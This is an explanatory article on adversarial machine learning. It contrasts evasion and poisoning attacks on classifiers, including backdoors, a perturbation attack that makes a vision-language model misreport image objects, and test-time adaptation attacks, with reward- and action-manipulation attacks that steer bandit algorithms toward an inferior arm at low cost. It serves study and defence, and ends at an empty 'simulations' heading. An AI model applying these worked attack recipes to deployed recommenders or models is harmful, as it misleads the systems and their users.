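# Adversarial attacks on bandit algorithms and on classifiers: how and why they differ

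## Classifiers, bandit algorithms and the basic attack on each

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate change to the data that reaches the system, meant to make it answer or act wrongly. Most research on such attacks concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function, fixed after training, that assigns a label to each input, such as "panda" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. A smaller body of work, most of it from 2018 onwards, concerns bandit algorithms. These repeatedly pick one of several options and learn only from the reward of the option picked, as when a news site tries out headlines on its visitors. Small changes to their data can make both kinds of system go badly wrong, but for different reasons, which stem from how each one normally works.

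### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Training a classifier starts with a set of inputs and their correct labels. An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The classifier has adjustable numbers called weights, and a loss function measures how badly its output for x fits the correct label y. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss is low, then stops. After that, the same input always gets the same label, however many other inputs the classifier has processed.

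The weakness became known through work on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly labelled image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and every image they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples, a term now used for any input changed slightly on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong.

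Random changes of the same size do far less harm. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet the network still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different digits, so the flaw was not specific to one training run.

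"Slightly" needs a measure. The usual one is a ball around the original input: all the points within a distance ε of it, for some chosen way of measuring distance (a norm). Under the maximum norm, the most common choice for images, the ball holds every input in which no single coordinate differs from the original by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, ε limits the overall length of the change. The robust error of a classifier f is then the share of inputs whose ball contains at least one point that f gets wrong:

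robust error = average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y],

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary error rate. It is a worst-case quantity, and for a large network nobody can simply read off the maximum. An attack that finds a bad point proves that one exists; an attack that finds none proves little. Measured figures are therefore usually lower bounds on the robust error.

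In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues replaced the error count with the loss and trained networks to keep the worst-case loss low, a defence now known as adversarial training. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. This was a record at the time, but it still meant a robust error of at least 54%.

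The simplest way to look for a bad point is the gradient-sign step, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each coordinate, the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate rises. The attacker computes it once and moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

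x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps of this kind and pull the result back into the ball whenever it strays outside.

### A linear example, and why dimension matters

A simple classifier multiplies each of 1,000 input coordinates by a weight, adds up the products, and assigns label A if the total score is positive and label B if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and an input has a score of 3, so its label is A. The attacker moves each coordinate by 0.05, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but all 1,000 together lower it by 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. The score drops from 3 to −2, which changes the label to B.

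For a linear classifier, the gradient-sign step produces this move, and no other point in the ball has a lower score. Moves of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out. The total change in the score would have a standard deviation of 0.005 × √1,000, about 0.16, so the score would stay close to 3.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that an attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the limit on the change to each coordinate, m is the average size of the weights and n is their number. With ε fixed, the shift grows in proportion to n. Ordinary scores also grow with n, but more slowly. If the coordinates have a size of about 1 and their signs are unrelated to the weights, a typical score is about 0.1 × √n. With 1,000 coordinates that is 3.2, roughly the score in the example. With 10 coordinates a typical score is 0.32 and the attacker can shift it by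 only 0.05, too little to flip the label. With 100,000 coordinates the typical score is 32 and the shift is 500.

The attacker needs an even smaller change when it is measured by Euclidean length. The shortest change that brings the score of 3 down to zero has length 3/√10, about 0.95, while the input has length about 32. That is a relative change of 3%, or roughly 1/√d for d = 1,000. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a similar result for convolutional networks (the classic architecture for images) with random weights, which are far more complicated functions. Under mild conditions, a single gradient step of relative size about 1/√d changes the label with probability at least 0.95.

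Their argument is similar to the arithmetic above. With high probability, the network's output at the input is at most some constant a, and its gradient there has length at least some constant C. The gradient also changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C of the input, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Moving a distance 2a/C downhill therefore lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which takes it below zero.

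Those networks are untrained, though, and trained ones are less simple. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, their one-step attack drove a simple linear-type classifier to 99.9% error and a deeper network to 89.4%. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly by following trained networks along the line from an input to its adversarial version. The two points lay on different linear pieces of the function, and the function bent more often along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The linear sum explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain what happens inside a trained network.

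The problem persists in larger models. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images in ordinary language. They changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, or 1.6%. In 38% of image pairs, the model then gave the attacker's chosen object as the main one, and answered that this object was present and the real one was not. The attack relied on full access to the model's internals, and the researchers did not test whether the changes would survive compression or rescaling.

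### Bandit algorithms

The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of them, each with a different and unknown average payout, and has to find out which is best while paying for every try. A bandit algorithm is in the same position. The options are called arms, and picking one is called pulling it. There are K arms and T rounds, and each round goes as follows:

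1. The algorithm pulls one arm.
2. It receives a reward, drawn at random from that arm's distribution, whose mean is unknown to it.
3. It updates its records, and the next round begins.

The algorithm gets no information about the rewards that the arms it did not choose would have given. This is called bandit feedback. An investor who buys one stock can still see how all the others did, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out, but a news site that shows one headline never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on another. Bandit feedback also distinguishes bandit problems from ordinary classifier training, where the data set exists beforehand. A bandit algorithm's own choices determine what data it collects, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023) stress in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. Bandit algorithms are in wide commercial use,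 and Foster and Rakhlin list documented deployments at Uber, Adyen and Expedia.

From here on, the example is a news site with two articles that could fill its top slot. Each visitor is one round, and the reward is a score for the visitor's engagement with the article, perhaps based on reading time. The first article has a mean reward of 0.6 and the second 0.5. Each article's rewards follow a normal distribution around its mean, with standard deviation σ = 0.1. The site wants to show the first article, but an attacker wants it to show the second. The second article is therefore the target arm, which is the inferior arm that the attacker wants the algorithm to pull.

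The standard measure of a bandit algorithm's performance is regret, the reward lost over all rounds compared with always pulling the best arm. Regret is calculated from the arms' true mean rewards, even if the algorithm received different numbers. If Δ is the gap between an arm's mean and the best mean, each pull of that arm adds Δ to the regret, so total regret is the sum over arms of gap times number of pulls. On the news site, each showing of the second article adds 0.1. Over 10,000 visitors, regret is 1,000 if the site always shows the second article, 500 if it chooses by coin toss, and less than ten if it uses a good algorithm.

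### Three rules for picking an arm

A bandit algorithm has to explore, which means pulling arms that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. A greedy algorithm, which tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the highest average reward so far, can settle on the worse arm. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two arms. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. With probability 1/4, the second arm gives 0 on its first pull, and the greedy algorithm never pulls it again because its average stays at 0 while the first arm's stays at 1/2. If the algorithm saw both arms' rewards in every round, it would soon correct the mistake.

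Epsilon-greedy does this at random. In round t, it pulls a random arm with probability εₜ and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average reward. (This ε is a probability, unrelated to the radius of the ball.) If εₜ stays constant, the algorithm keeps wasting the same share of rounds, so εₜ is usually set to shrink over time, often in proportion to 1/t.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, leaves nothing to chance. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. In the version that Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) use in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, that total is

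estimated mean + 3σ √(log t / N),

where N is the number of times the algorithm has pulled the arm and log is the natural logarithm. The bonus shrinks as N grows. It creeps up again, very slowly, while the arm sits idle, so that every arm eventually gets another try.

Thompson sampling, the oldest of the three, comes from a 1933 paper by William Thompson on clinical trials. For each arm, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the arm's possible mean, based on its rewards so far. Each round, it draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For rewards of 0 or 1, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) describes the standard method, which uses a beta distribution that starts flat. One of its parameters goes up by one after each success, and the other goes up by one after each failure. For bell-curve rewards such as the news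 site's, the distribution also starts flat, then becomes a bell curve centered on the arm's average reward, with standard deviation σ/√N.

As a result, the algorithm explores only arms that still have a chance of being the best. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with three arms, which the algorithm pulls with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second arm is almost never pulled because it has almost no chance of being the best. On the news site, suppose that the averages are accurate and the first article's mean is well established. After 4 showings of the second article, its draw exceeds 0.6 in about 2% of rounds. After 16 showings, it does so in about 0.003% of rounds.

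### Why inferior arms get only about log T pulls

All three rules, when well tuned, pull an inferior arm a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of T. The reason is easiest to see in UCB. Once the first article has been shown many times, its bonus is close to zero, and the second article can be chosen only while its own bonus makes up the gap of 0.1. Setting 3σ √(log t / N) equal to 0.1, with σ = 0.1, gives N = 9 log t. That is about 83 showings in 10,000 rounds, and ten times as many rounds would add only 21 more. In a UCB simulation of 10 million rounds, Jun and colleagues counted 156 pulls of the worse arm; the formula gives 145.

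This rough count assumes the averages are accurate. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) prove a bound without that assumption in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. UCB can pull an inferior arm only if the best arm's total is below its true mean, the inferior arm's average exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus, or the inferior arm has had so few pulls that its bonus is still more than half the gap. The first two events are so improbable that together they account for only a few pulls over all rounds. The third can no longer hold once the arm has had 36 (σ/Δ)² log T pulls, about 332 on the news site. The guarantee is four times the typical figure but grows just as slowly.

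With epsilon-greedy, the logarithm comes from the exploration schedule. If εₜ = 1/t, the expected number of exploratory rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, or roughly log T, and with two arms, half of those rounds on average go to the worse one. Jun and colleagues ran epsilon-greedy with the same gap and noise as on the news site and reported 6 pulls of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds.

Even a cleverer algorithm could not manage with fewer showings of the second article if it has to work on every site. A second site might be identical except that its second article has a mean just above 0.6. An algorithm can tell which site it is running on only by showing that article. If it stops testing the article while the chance of confusing the two sites is still well above 1/T, then on the second site it will, with that same chance, ignore the better article for most of the T rounds. Evidence builds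 up at a steady rate per showing, so reducing the chance of error to about 1/T takes a number of showings proportional to log T.

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins made this precise in 1985. For bell-curve rewards, the minimum is about 2 (σ/Δ)² log T for large T, or about 18 showings in 10,000 rounds on the news site. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved in *Thompson Sampling* that Thompson's method reaches the corresponding minimum for rewards of 0 or 1 in the long run, which had been an open question since 1933.

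Epsilon-greedy's 6 pulls are below the bound of 18, but the bound applies only to algorithms that do well on every problem, and a 1/t schedule is risky. About one time in six, the first reading of the better article is below 0.5, and the algorithm then switches to the worse one. With a 1/t schedule, there is a 10% chance that no exploratory round returns to the better article between round 10 and round 1,000. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that epsilon-greedy's logarithmic guarantee requires a schedule matched to the size of the gap, which in practice nobody knows in advance.

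### The two attacks

An attack on the classifier changes a single input, within the ball, so that the trained classifier mislabels it. An attack on the bandit algorithm changes some of the rewards before the algorithm receives them, so that its own selection rule leads it to show the second article to almost every visitor.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhu, 2019) treats both attacks as problems of control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal with little effort. The attack on a trained classifier is then a single step, in which the attacker makes one change and the classifier assigns one label. The attack on a bandit algorithm runs over many rounds, and the attacker steers the algorithm's record of how often it has pulled each arm and the average reward from each. For the news site, that record consists of four numbers.

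## What the attacker changes, when, and what counts as success

Researchers usually sort attacks on machine learning by when they happen. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines evasion as an attack on the inputs of a deployed model and poisoning as an attack during training. This distinction suits classifiers, which are trained and then deployed. A bandit algorithm does both at once, learning from every visitor to the news site as it serves them.

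### Evasion and poisoning of classifiers

The adversarial examples described so far are all evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes an input by at most ε but cannot change the model. In a targeted attack, only one particular wrong label counts as success. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but NIST notes that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

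In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples, and the natural measure of its effort is the share of the training set it controls. An availability attack succeeds if it makes the model worse on everything, and a targeted attack succeeds if it changes the model's answers for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack succeeds if the model learns to give a label of the attacker's choice to any later input that carries some pattern, such as a small patch in a photograph. In "clean-label" versions of these attacks, the attacker controls only the examples, and someone else labels them.

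### Five points of attack on a bandit algorithm

The best-studied attack on bandit algorithms changes rewards. In Jun and colleagues' version, the attacker intercepts each reward before it reaches the algorithm. In round t it sees which arm the algorithm pulled and the true reward, then subtracts an amount αₜ (possibly zero or negative). The attacker knows which algorithm it faces and how noisy the rewards are, but not the arms' mean rewards. This access is plausible on large sites, where separate systems choose the arm, collect the reward and update the policy, and someone could interfere where the records are combined. The attacker in the corruption model is weaker because it must choose its changes before it knows which arm the algorithm will pull.

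The cost of the attack is the sum of |αₜ| over all T rounds. The attack succeeds if the algorithm pulls the target arm in T − o(T) rounds and the cost is also o(T). Here o(T) means any quantity whose ratio to T goes to zero as T grows, such as √T or log T, but not T/100.

Some attackers falsify the context instead of the reward. The context is information about the current visitor, which many sites supply to the algorithm. In *Learning to Attack* (2026), for example, the attacker observes the true contexts and the chosen arms but never the rewards. Other attackers can change the action that the system carries out, or tamper with stored data before the algorithm learns from it. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) objected that nobody can overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers. They studied attackers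 who can only add fake records, as a restaurant might do with invented reviews.

| What the attacker changes | What it sees first | How cost is counted | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The pulled arm and its true reward | Total size of the changes | Target arm pulled in T − o(T) rounds |
| Contexts | The true context | Total size of the changes | High regret on the true contexts, or many pulls of the target arm |
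| The action carried out | The arm the algorithm chose, and past rewards | Number of rounds with a swapped action | Algorithm chooses the target arm in nearly all rounds |
| Logged rewards | The whole log | Euclidean length of the list of changes | Target arm pulled in the next round with high probability |
| Nothing genuine; it adds fake records | The history so far | Number of fake records, sometimes also how far they stray from the truth | Target arm pulled in T − o(T) genuine rounds |

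The attack on logged rewards applies to a site that follows a fixed rule all day and updates it overnight. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) let the attacker alter the day's rewards just before the update. Unlike in the other attacks, the goal is to find the smallest change that makes the algorithm pull the target arm next with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability cannot always be 1, because epsilon-greedy sometimes pulls a random arm regardless of what the log contains.

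For epsilon-greedy, the best attack is easy to work out. Suppose the log has 800 showings of the first article, with an average reward of 0.6, and 200 of the second, with an average of 0.5. The shortest list of changes that makes the averages equal lowers each of the 800 rewards by 0.02 and raises each of the 200 by 0.08. Both averages are then 0.58, and making the changes slightly larger puts the second article ahead. The length of this list is √(800 × 0.02² + 200 × 0.08²), or about 1.26. The second article's rewards change more because it has fewer records, so changing each one moves its average further. The calculation closely resembles finding the shortest change that flips a linear classifier. In both, the attacker makes one set of changes to existing data, just large enough to change one decision.

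### Two yardsticks

An attack during learning has to work over a whole run, and researchers therefore measure it differently from an adversarial example.

| | Attack on a trained classifier | Attack on a learning bandit algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of judgement | One input | A whole run of T rounds |
| Limit on the attacker | A change of at most ε to each input | A total cost that grows more slowly than T |
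| Success | A wrong label for that input, now | The target arm pulled in all but a vanishing share of rounds |
| Effect on what follows | None: the next input gets its usual label | The false rewards stay in the averages that guide later pulls |
| Usual summary | Robust error at a given ε | Pulls of the target arm and total cost, as T grows |

Evasion does badly by the standard used for bandit attacks because the total change grows in proportion to the number of inputs. To make a classifier mislabel 10,000 images, the attacker has to alter all 10,000. Some attacks on bandit algorithms fail for the same reason. Adding 0.2 to every reward of the second article would make it look like the better one, but the attacker would have to keep adding 0.2 for almost every visitor, for a total of about 2,000 over 10,000 visitors and 20,000 over 100,000.

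Many attacks on bandit algorithms would not qualify under the standard used for classifiers, which limits the change to each input. Jun and colleagues limit the total change to the rewards but not the change in any one round. Their attacker could change a reward of 0.6 to −5, although a real site with a five-star scale would reject that value. Later work often keeps false rewards within the valid range.

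Growth rates are also a poor guide to the cost over any particular number of rounds. A cost of 50√T is o(T), yet over 10,000 visitors it amounts to 5,000, or 0.5 per visitor, which is five times the gap between the two articles. For attacks on an algorithm that updates after every round, Liu and Shroff require only that the number of target pulls grow in proportion to T, not that it reach T − o(T). This is enough to make regret grow in proportion to T.

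### Changing the action instead of the reward

An attacker who controls which action the system carries out does not need to alter the rewards. Suppose the news site has a third article with a mean reward of 0.3. Whenever the algorithm picks the first article, the attacker shows the third instead. The algorithm receives a genuine reward from the third article but records it under the first. The first article's average falls towards 0.3, well below the second article's 0.5, and the algorithm settles on the second. By the earlier rough count for UCB, a gap of 0.2 means that the algorithm picks the first article about 21 times in 10,000 rounds, so the attacker needs only about 21 swaps.

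Liu and Lai (2020) showed in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* that the attacker need not know beforehand which arm is worst. The attacker knows which arm really produced each reward, information the algorithm lacks, so it can keep accurate averages. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each average, and whenever the algorithm chooses an arm other than the target, it swaps that choice for the arm with the lowest result. This rule is the reverse of UCB's, and it soon settles on the worst arm. Against UCB, the number of swaps grows only as log T, and the algorithm chooses the target arm in all the remaining rounds. In a simulation with ten arms, the attack made UCB choose the target very often, even though the target's mean was 0.2 and the best arm's was 1.0.

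Swapping actions works only if some arm is worse than the target, because the attacker can only draw rewards from existing arms. An attacker who rewrites rewards can instead make any arm look as bad as necessary. On the original two-article site, the second article is itself the worst arm, so showing it in place of the first could lower the first article's average no further than 0.5. UCB would then choose the two about equally often, and the attacker would have to swap in about half of all rounds.

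Liu and Lai proved that if the target is the worst arm, an attacker whose total manipulation grows only as log T cannot keep UCB's pulls of other arms to a logarithmic number. The theorem guarantees only that these pulls grow at least as fast as a small power of T, with an exponent below 0.071 for two arms, so they could still be a vanishing share of the rounds. It does not cover an attacker who manipulates more.

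### "Adversarial bandits" are something else

The term "adversarial bandit" is older than this research and refers to a different problem. In the bandit problems discussed so far, each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. In an adversarial bandit problem, an imagined opponent may set every arm's reward in every round to any value within fixed bounds. Those rewards are real, so if the opponent sets a reward of 0.2, the site earns 0.2, and the algorithm ought to take it into account. Regret compares the algorithm's total reward with that of the best single arm in hindsight. Exp3, the classic algorithm for this problem, chooses arms partly at random and keeps its regret to roughly √T whatever the opponent does.

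An algorithm under attack receives false rewards, but its performance depends on the true ones. A single problem can include both an opponent who sets the true rewards and one who falsifies them. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, call the first the "environmental adversary" and reserve "attacker" for the second.

An algorithm built to withstand an environmental adversary can still be vulnerable to an attacker, because its regret guarantee applies to the rewards it receives, even if they have been altered. If the attacker replaces the rewards according to a plan fixed in advance, the algorithm behaves exactly as it would if the replacements were real. When the target arm is clearly the best one under the replaced rewards, the algorithm must pull it in almost every round to keep its regret low, so the guarantee helps the attacker.

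A successful attack may not be visible in the regret. Ma and Zhou give an example with two arms, stated in losses instead of rewards. The target arm loses 1 in every round and the other loses 1 − 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. With 10,000 rounds, the second loss is 0.99. If the attack fully succeeds and the learner pulls the target arm every time, the regret is √T, or 100, which is no more than one expects from a good algorithm for such problems. This cannot happen on the news site, because the gap between the arms stays at 0.1 however long the run.

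### Frozen policies, poisoned classifiers and models that adapt

Suppose the news site switches off learning and keeps the rule its bandit algorithm has learned. False rewards now have no effect. If the rule ignores context, every visitor gets the same article and the attacker has no input to change either. If the rule uses context, it maps a visitor's data to an article just as a classifier maps an image to a label. Making a small change to that data so that the visitor gets the wrong article is then ordinary evasion, and it doesn't affect the next visitor. If a site updates its rule overnight, the rule stays fixed all day, and the site becomes open to poisoning again at each update.

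In the reverse case, an algorithm starts from a poisoned log but then learns from genuine feedback, which can help the defender. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reward Suppression* that genuine rewards gradually dilute the fake high rewards logged for the target arm. If the target's true mean is close to the lowest possible reward, the number of fake records an attacker needs against UCB grows roughly as T^(2/3), compared with log T for a target well above that minimum.

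Poisoning a classifier's training data is more like attacking a bandit algorithm than evasion is, because the poisoned classifier and the attacked bandit algorithm both learn from false data. But the clean examples remain in the classifier's training set, so anyone who finds and removes the bad ones can retrain it on the rest. A bandit algorithm that has stopped choosing an option no longer collects the rewards that would correct its estimate of that option.

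Retraining can blur this distinction. NIST describes systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators regularly retrain these detectors on readings from the running plant, which lets an attacker slip false signals into the next training set. If every reading enters that set whether or not the detector raises an alarm, this is poisoning repeated at intervals. If the alarms determine which readings enter, the detector's mistakes also affect what it learns next, and the situation begins to resemble a bandit problem.

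Test-time adaptation is the hardest case to place. Here a deployed classifier adjusts itself to the unlabelled inputs it receives, for example when a camera has to work in fog. It usually adapts in batches, and many methods recompute the average and spread of the network's internal signals over each batch, so the label of one image depends on the others. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, exploited this on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. With 10 malicious images in a batch of 200, they could make the model give another, unaltered image a label of their choice in at least 92.8% of trials for all six adaptation methods they tested. With 20, they raised the error on unaltered images from 43–48% to 70–79% for three of these methods.

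This attack differs from ordinary evasion because the attacker doesn't alter the victim's image. It also needs no access to the original training data. It doesn't depend on lasting learning, since it worked best, at 99.5% with 10 malicious images, on the method that only recomputes the batch statistics and carries nothing over to the next batch.

Wu and colleagues gave their attacker the model's current parameters and a view of other users' images. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker neither and found most methods more robust than earlier work had suggested. The main exceptions were methods that train on their own predictions without filtering them. On CIFAR10-C, a similarly damaged set of small images, the paper's strongest attack raised the error of one such method, TENT, from 19.7% to 73.9%. Every attack in the comparison added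 less than five percentage points to the error of CoTTA and ROID, which average the model's parameters over many updates.

Restricted attackers can still do precise damage. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, made models mislabel images that carried a chosen pattern, with about 90% success, while predictions for other images stayed close to normal. Their attacker knew the original model but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images. Earlier targeted attacks also made models mislabel images similar to the intended targets, and the resulting surge in one label would have been easy to notice.

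The two problems therefore differ in whether the system keeps learning from data that its own choices produce. A learning bandit algorithm does, but a frozen policy and an ordinary poisoned classifier don't. A model that trains on its own predictions partly does, because one wrong label can help cause the next. But the images keep arriving whatever labels the model gives them, whereas the news site gets no new reward for an article it has stopped showing.

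## How changing a few rewards redirects a bandit algorithm

Suppose first that the attacker knows every arm's mean reward. On the news site, the first article earns 0.6 on average and the target article 0.5. Whenever the algorithm shows the first article, the attacker subtracts 0.2 from the reward before the algorithm receives it. Of that, 0.1 cancels the gap between the articles, and the other 0.1 is a safety margin. When the algorithm shows the target article, the attacker leaves the reward unchanged.

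For any number of arms, write μᵢ for the mean reward of arm i and m for the margin. The attacker then subtracts

αₜ = max(μᵢ − μ_target + m, 0)

whenever the algorithm pulls a non-target arm i. An arm that already lies below the target by at least the margin needs no change.

Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack and give a short proof that it works. Subtracting a fixed amount from all of an arm's rewards lowers its mean without changing the noise. The algorithm therefore receives exactly the data it would get on a site with no attack where the first article has a mean of 0.4 and the second is the best arm, with a mean of 0.5.

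A good bandit algorithm keeps its regret below C log T on every such site, for some constant C, so it can pull an arm with gap Δ at most (C/Δ) log T times. All remaining rounds go to the target. The attacker changes the reward by a fixed amount on each non-target pull, so the total change also grows only as log T. The proof assumes nothing about the algorithm except low regret.

An attacker who knows the arms' mean rewards only roughly can subtract the same amount, A, from every reward that a non-target arm gives. This works only if A exceeds the largest gap in mean reward between the target and any better arm. Jun and colleagues tested the attack over 10,000 rounds on two arms with means of 1 and 0 and a noise level of 0.1, with the worse arm as the target. With A = 1.2, the algorithms pulled the target almost every time. With A = 0.8, the attack failed because the better arm still appeared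 to be ahead by 0.2.

### Lowering the rival or raising the target

Suppose the news site runs UCB for 100,000 visitors. After the subtraction, the first article appears worse by 0.1. By the rough count from earlier, UCB then shows it about 9σ² log T / 0.1² times, which is 9 × 11.5, or about 104. The attacker subtracts 0.2 each time, about 21 in total. The site shows the article that is actually worse to the other 99,896 visitors and loses about 9,990 in true reward.

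The alternative of adding 0.2 to every reward of the target article would produce the same behaviour. The observed means would be 0.6 and 0.7, with the same gap between them, so the algorithm would again show the first article about 104 times. But the attacker would have to change the reward in the other 99,896 rounds, for a total change of about 20,000.

| Visitors | Showings of the first article | Cost of lowering it by 0.2 | Cost of raising the target by 0.2 |
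|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 104 | 21 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 124 | 25 | 200,000 |

An attacker can steer a bandit algorithm toward a target arm by lowering the rewards of the other arms. The attacker then has to change a reward only when the algorithm picks one of those arms, which becomes rare if the attack works. If the attacker raises the target's rewards instead, it has to change them when the algorithm picks the target, so the number of changes grows as the attack succeeds.

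The total change an attack makes to the rewards also depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.05, UCB would show the first article about 414 times, and changing the reward by 0.15 each time would total 62. With a margin of 0.2, UCB would show it only 26 times, and the changes would total about 8. Larger individual changes can therefore reduce the total needed to attack UCB. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) uses this approach to bring the total down to roughly the square root of log T.

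### Working without the means

A real attacker would rarely know the mean rewards, but it sees each true reward before changing it, so it can estimate them. Jun and colleagues measure the uncertainty of an average over N rewards by a confidence width,

β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) × log(π²KN² / 3δ) ),

where K is the number of arms and δ is the chance of failure that the attacker accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average of every arm stays within β(N) of that arm's mean in every round.

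The constants in β(N) come from adding up the chances that any arm's average misses its mean by β(N) or more, over every N. For bell-curve noise, the chance that an average of N rewards misses its mean by η or more is at most 2 exp(−Nη²/2σ²). Setting η = β(N) makes this bound 6δ/(π²KN²). The sum of 1/N² over all N is π²/6, so the chances add up to at most δ/K for one arm and at most δ for all K arms. On the news site, with δ = 0.05, the width β(N) is 0.31 after one showing, 0.053 after 100 and 0.007 after 10,000.

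Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker makes sure that after every pull of a non-target arm i,

recorded average of i ≤ average of the target − 2β(N_target).

The recorded average is the average the algorithm keeps, including any false rewards. The attacker never changes the target arm's rewards, so that arm's average is based only on real rewards.

The limit is 2β below the target's average because that average may now be too high by up to β and may later be too low by up to β, so it can drop by at most 2β. The other arm's recorded average does not change until the algorithm pulls that arm again. The target therefore stays ahead until then, and epsilon-greedy pulls it in every round in which it does not explore at random.

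The attacker makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. Let S be the sum of the arm's earlier recorded rewards, r the new true reward, N the number of pulls including this one, and L the limit on the right-hand side. The change is

αₜ = max(S + r − N × L, 0).

Suppose the first article has nine recorded rewards averaging 0.4, the limit on the average is also 0.4, and the tenth reward is 0.6. The sum would be 3.6 + 0.6 = 4.2, but ten rewards can sum to at most 10 × 0.4 = 4.0, so the attacker subtracts 0.2 from the tenth. If the tenth reward had been 0.3, the sum would have been 3.9 and the attacker would have left the reward alone.

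The changes are much larger at the start, when the attacker knows little. If the site shows the target once and gets 0.5, the limit is 0.5 − 0.62 = −0.12. If the other article's first reward is 0.6, the attacker must then lower it by about 0.72. This large change can make later changes unnecessary. If the site next shows the other article after 100 showings of the target, and again gets 0.6, that article's recorded average is 0.24. This is below the limit, which has risen to 0.39, so the attacker doesn't need to change the second reward.

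### The bounds for epsilon-greedy and UCB

Over a whole run, Jun and colleagues prove that the changes to arm i add up to less than

Nᵢ × (Δᵢ + β(Nᵢ) + 3β(N_target)),

where Δᵢ is the amount by which arm i's true mean exceeds the target's, or zero if it does not. Epsilon-greedy now pulls arm i only when it explores, which happens about c log T times if the exploration probability in round t is cK/t. The total cost is then of the order of

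(sum of the gaps) × log T + σK √log T,

up to factors of log log T. The first term is the price of cancelling the gaps, and the second is the price of not knowing the means. For long runs the first dominates, so ignorance adds little.

No attack on this algorithm can do much better. Zuo proved that keeping epsilon-greedy away from the better of two arms requires changing the rewards by a total of at least the order of Δ log T, where Δ is the gap between the arms' mean rewards. Random exploration makes the algorithm pull the better arm about log T times, whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has to cancel the gap each time.

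UCB needs a stricter condition, because its bonus for uncertainty can bring back an arm with a low average. The attacker therefore subtracts a further margin Δ₀ from the limit. UCB then returns to arm i only when the arm's bonus exceeds Δ₀:

3σ √(log t / Nᵢ) > Δ₀, which means Nᵢ < 9σ² log t / Δ₀².

This is the same expression as in the rough count, with the attacker's chosen margin in place of the true gap. By the theorem, the algorithm pulls each non-target arm at most 2 + 9σ² log T / Δ₀² times, including the first pulls.

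For the news site, with 100,000 visitors, Δ₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees with a probability of at least 95% that UCB shows the first article at most about 106 times and that the attacker changes the rewards by at most about 43 in total. Around half of that total covers the gap and the margin, as in the attack with known means, and the other half allows for errors in the averages. An attacker who knows neither mean at the start therefore needs at most about twice the total change of 21 from before.

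### The simulations

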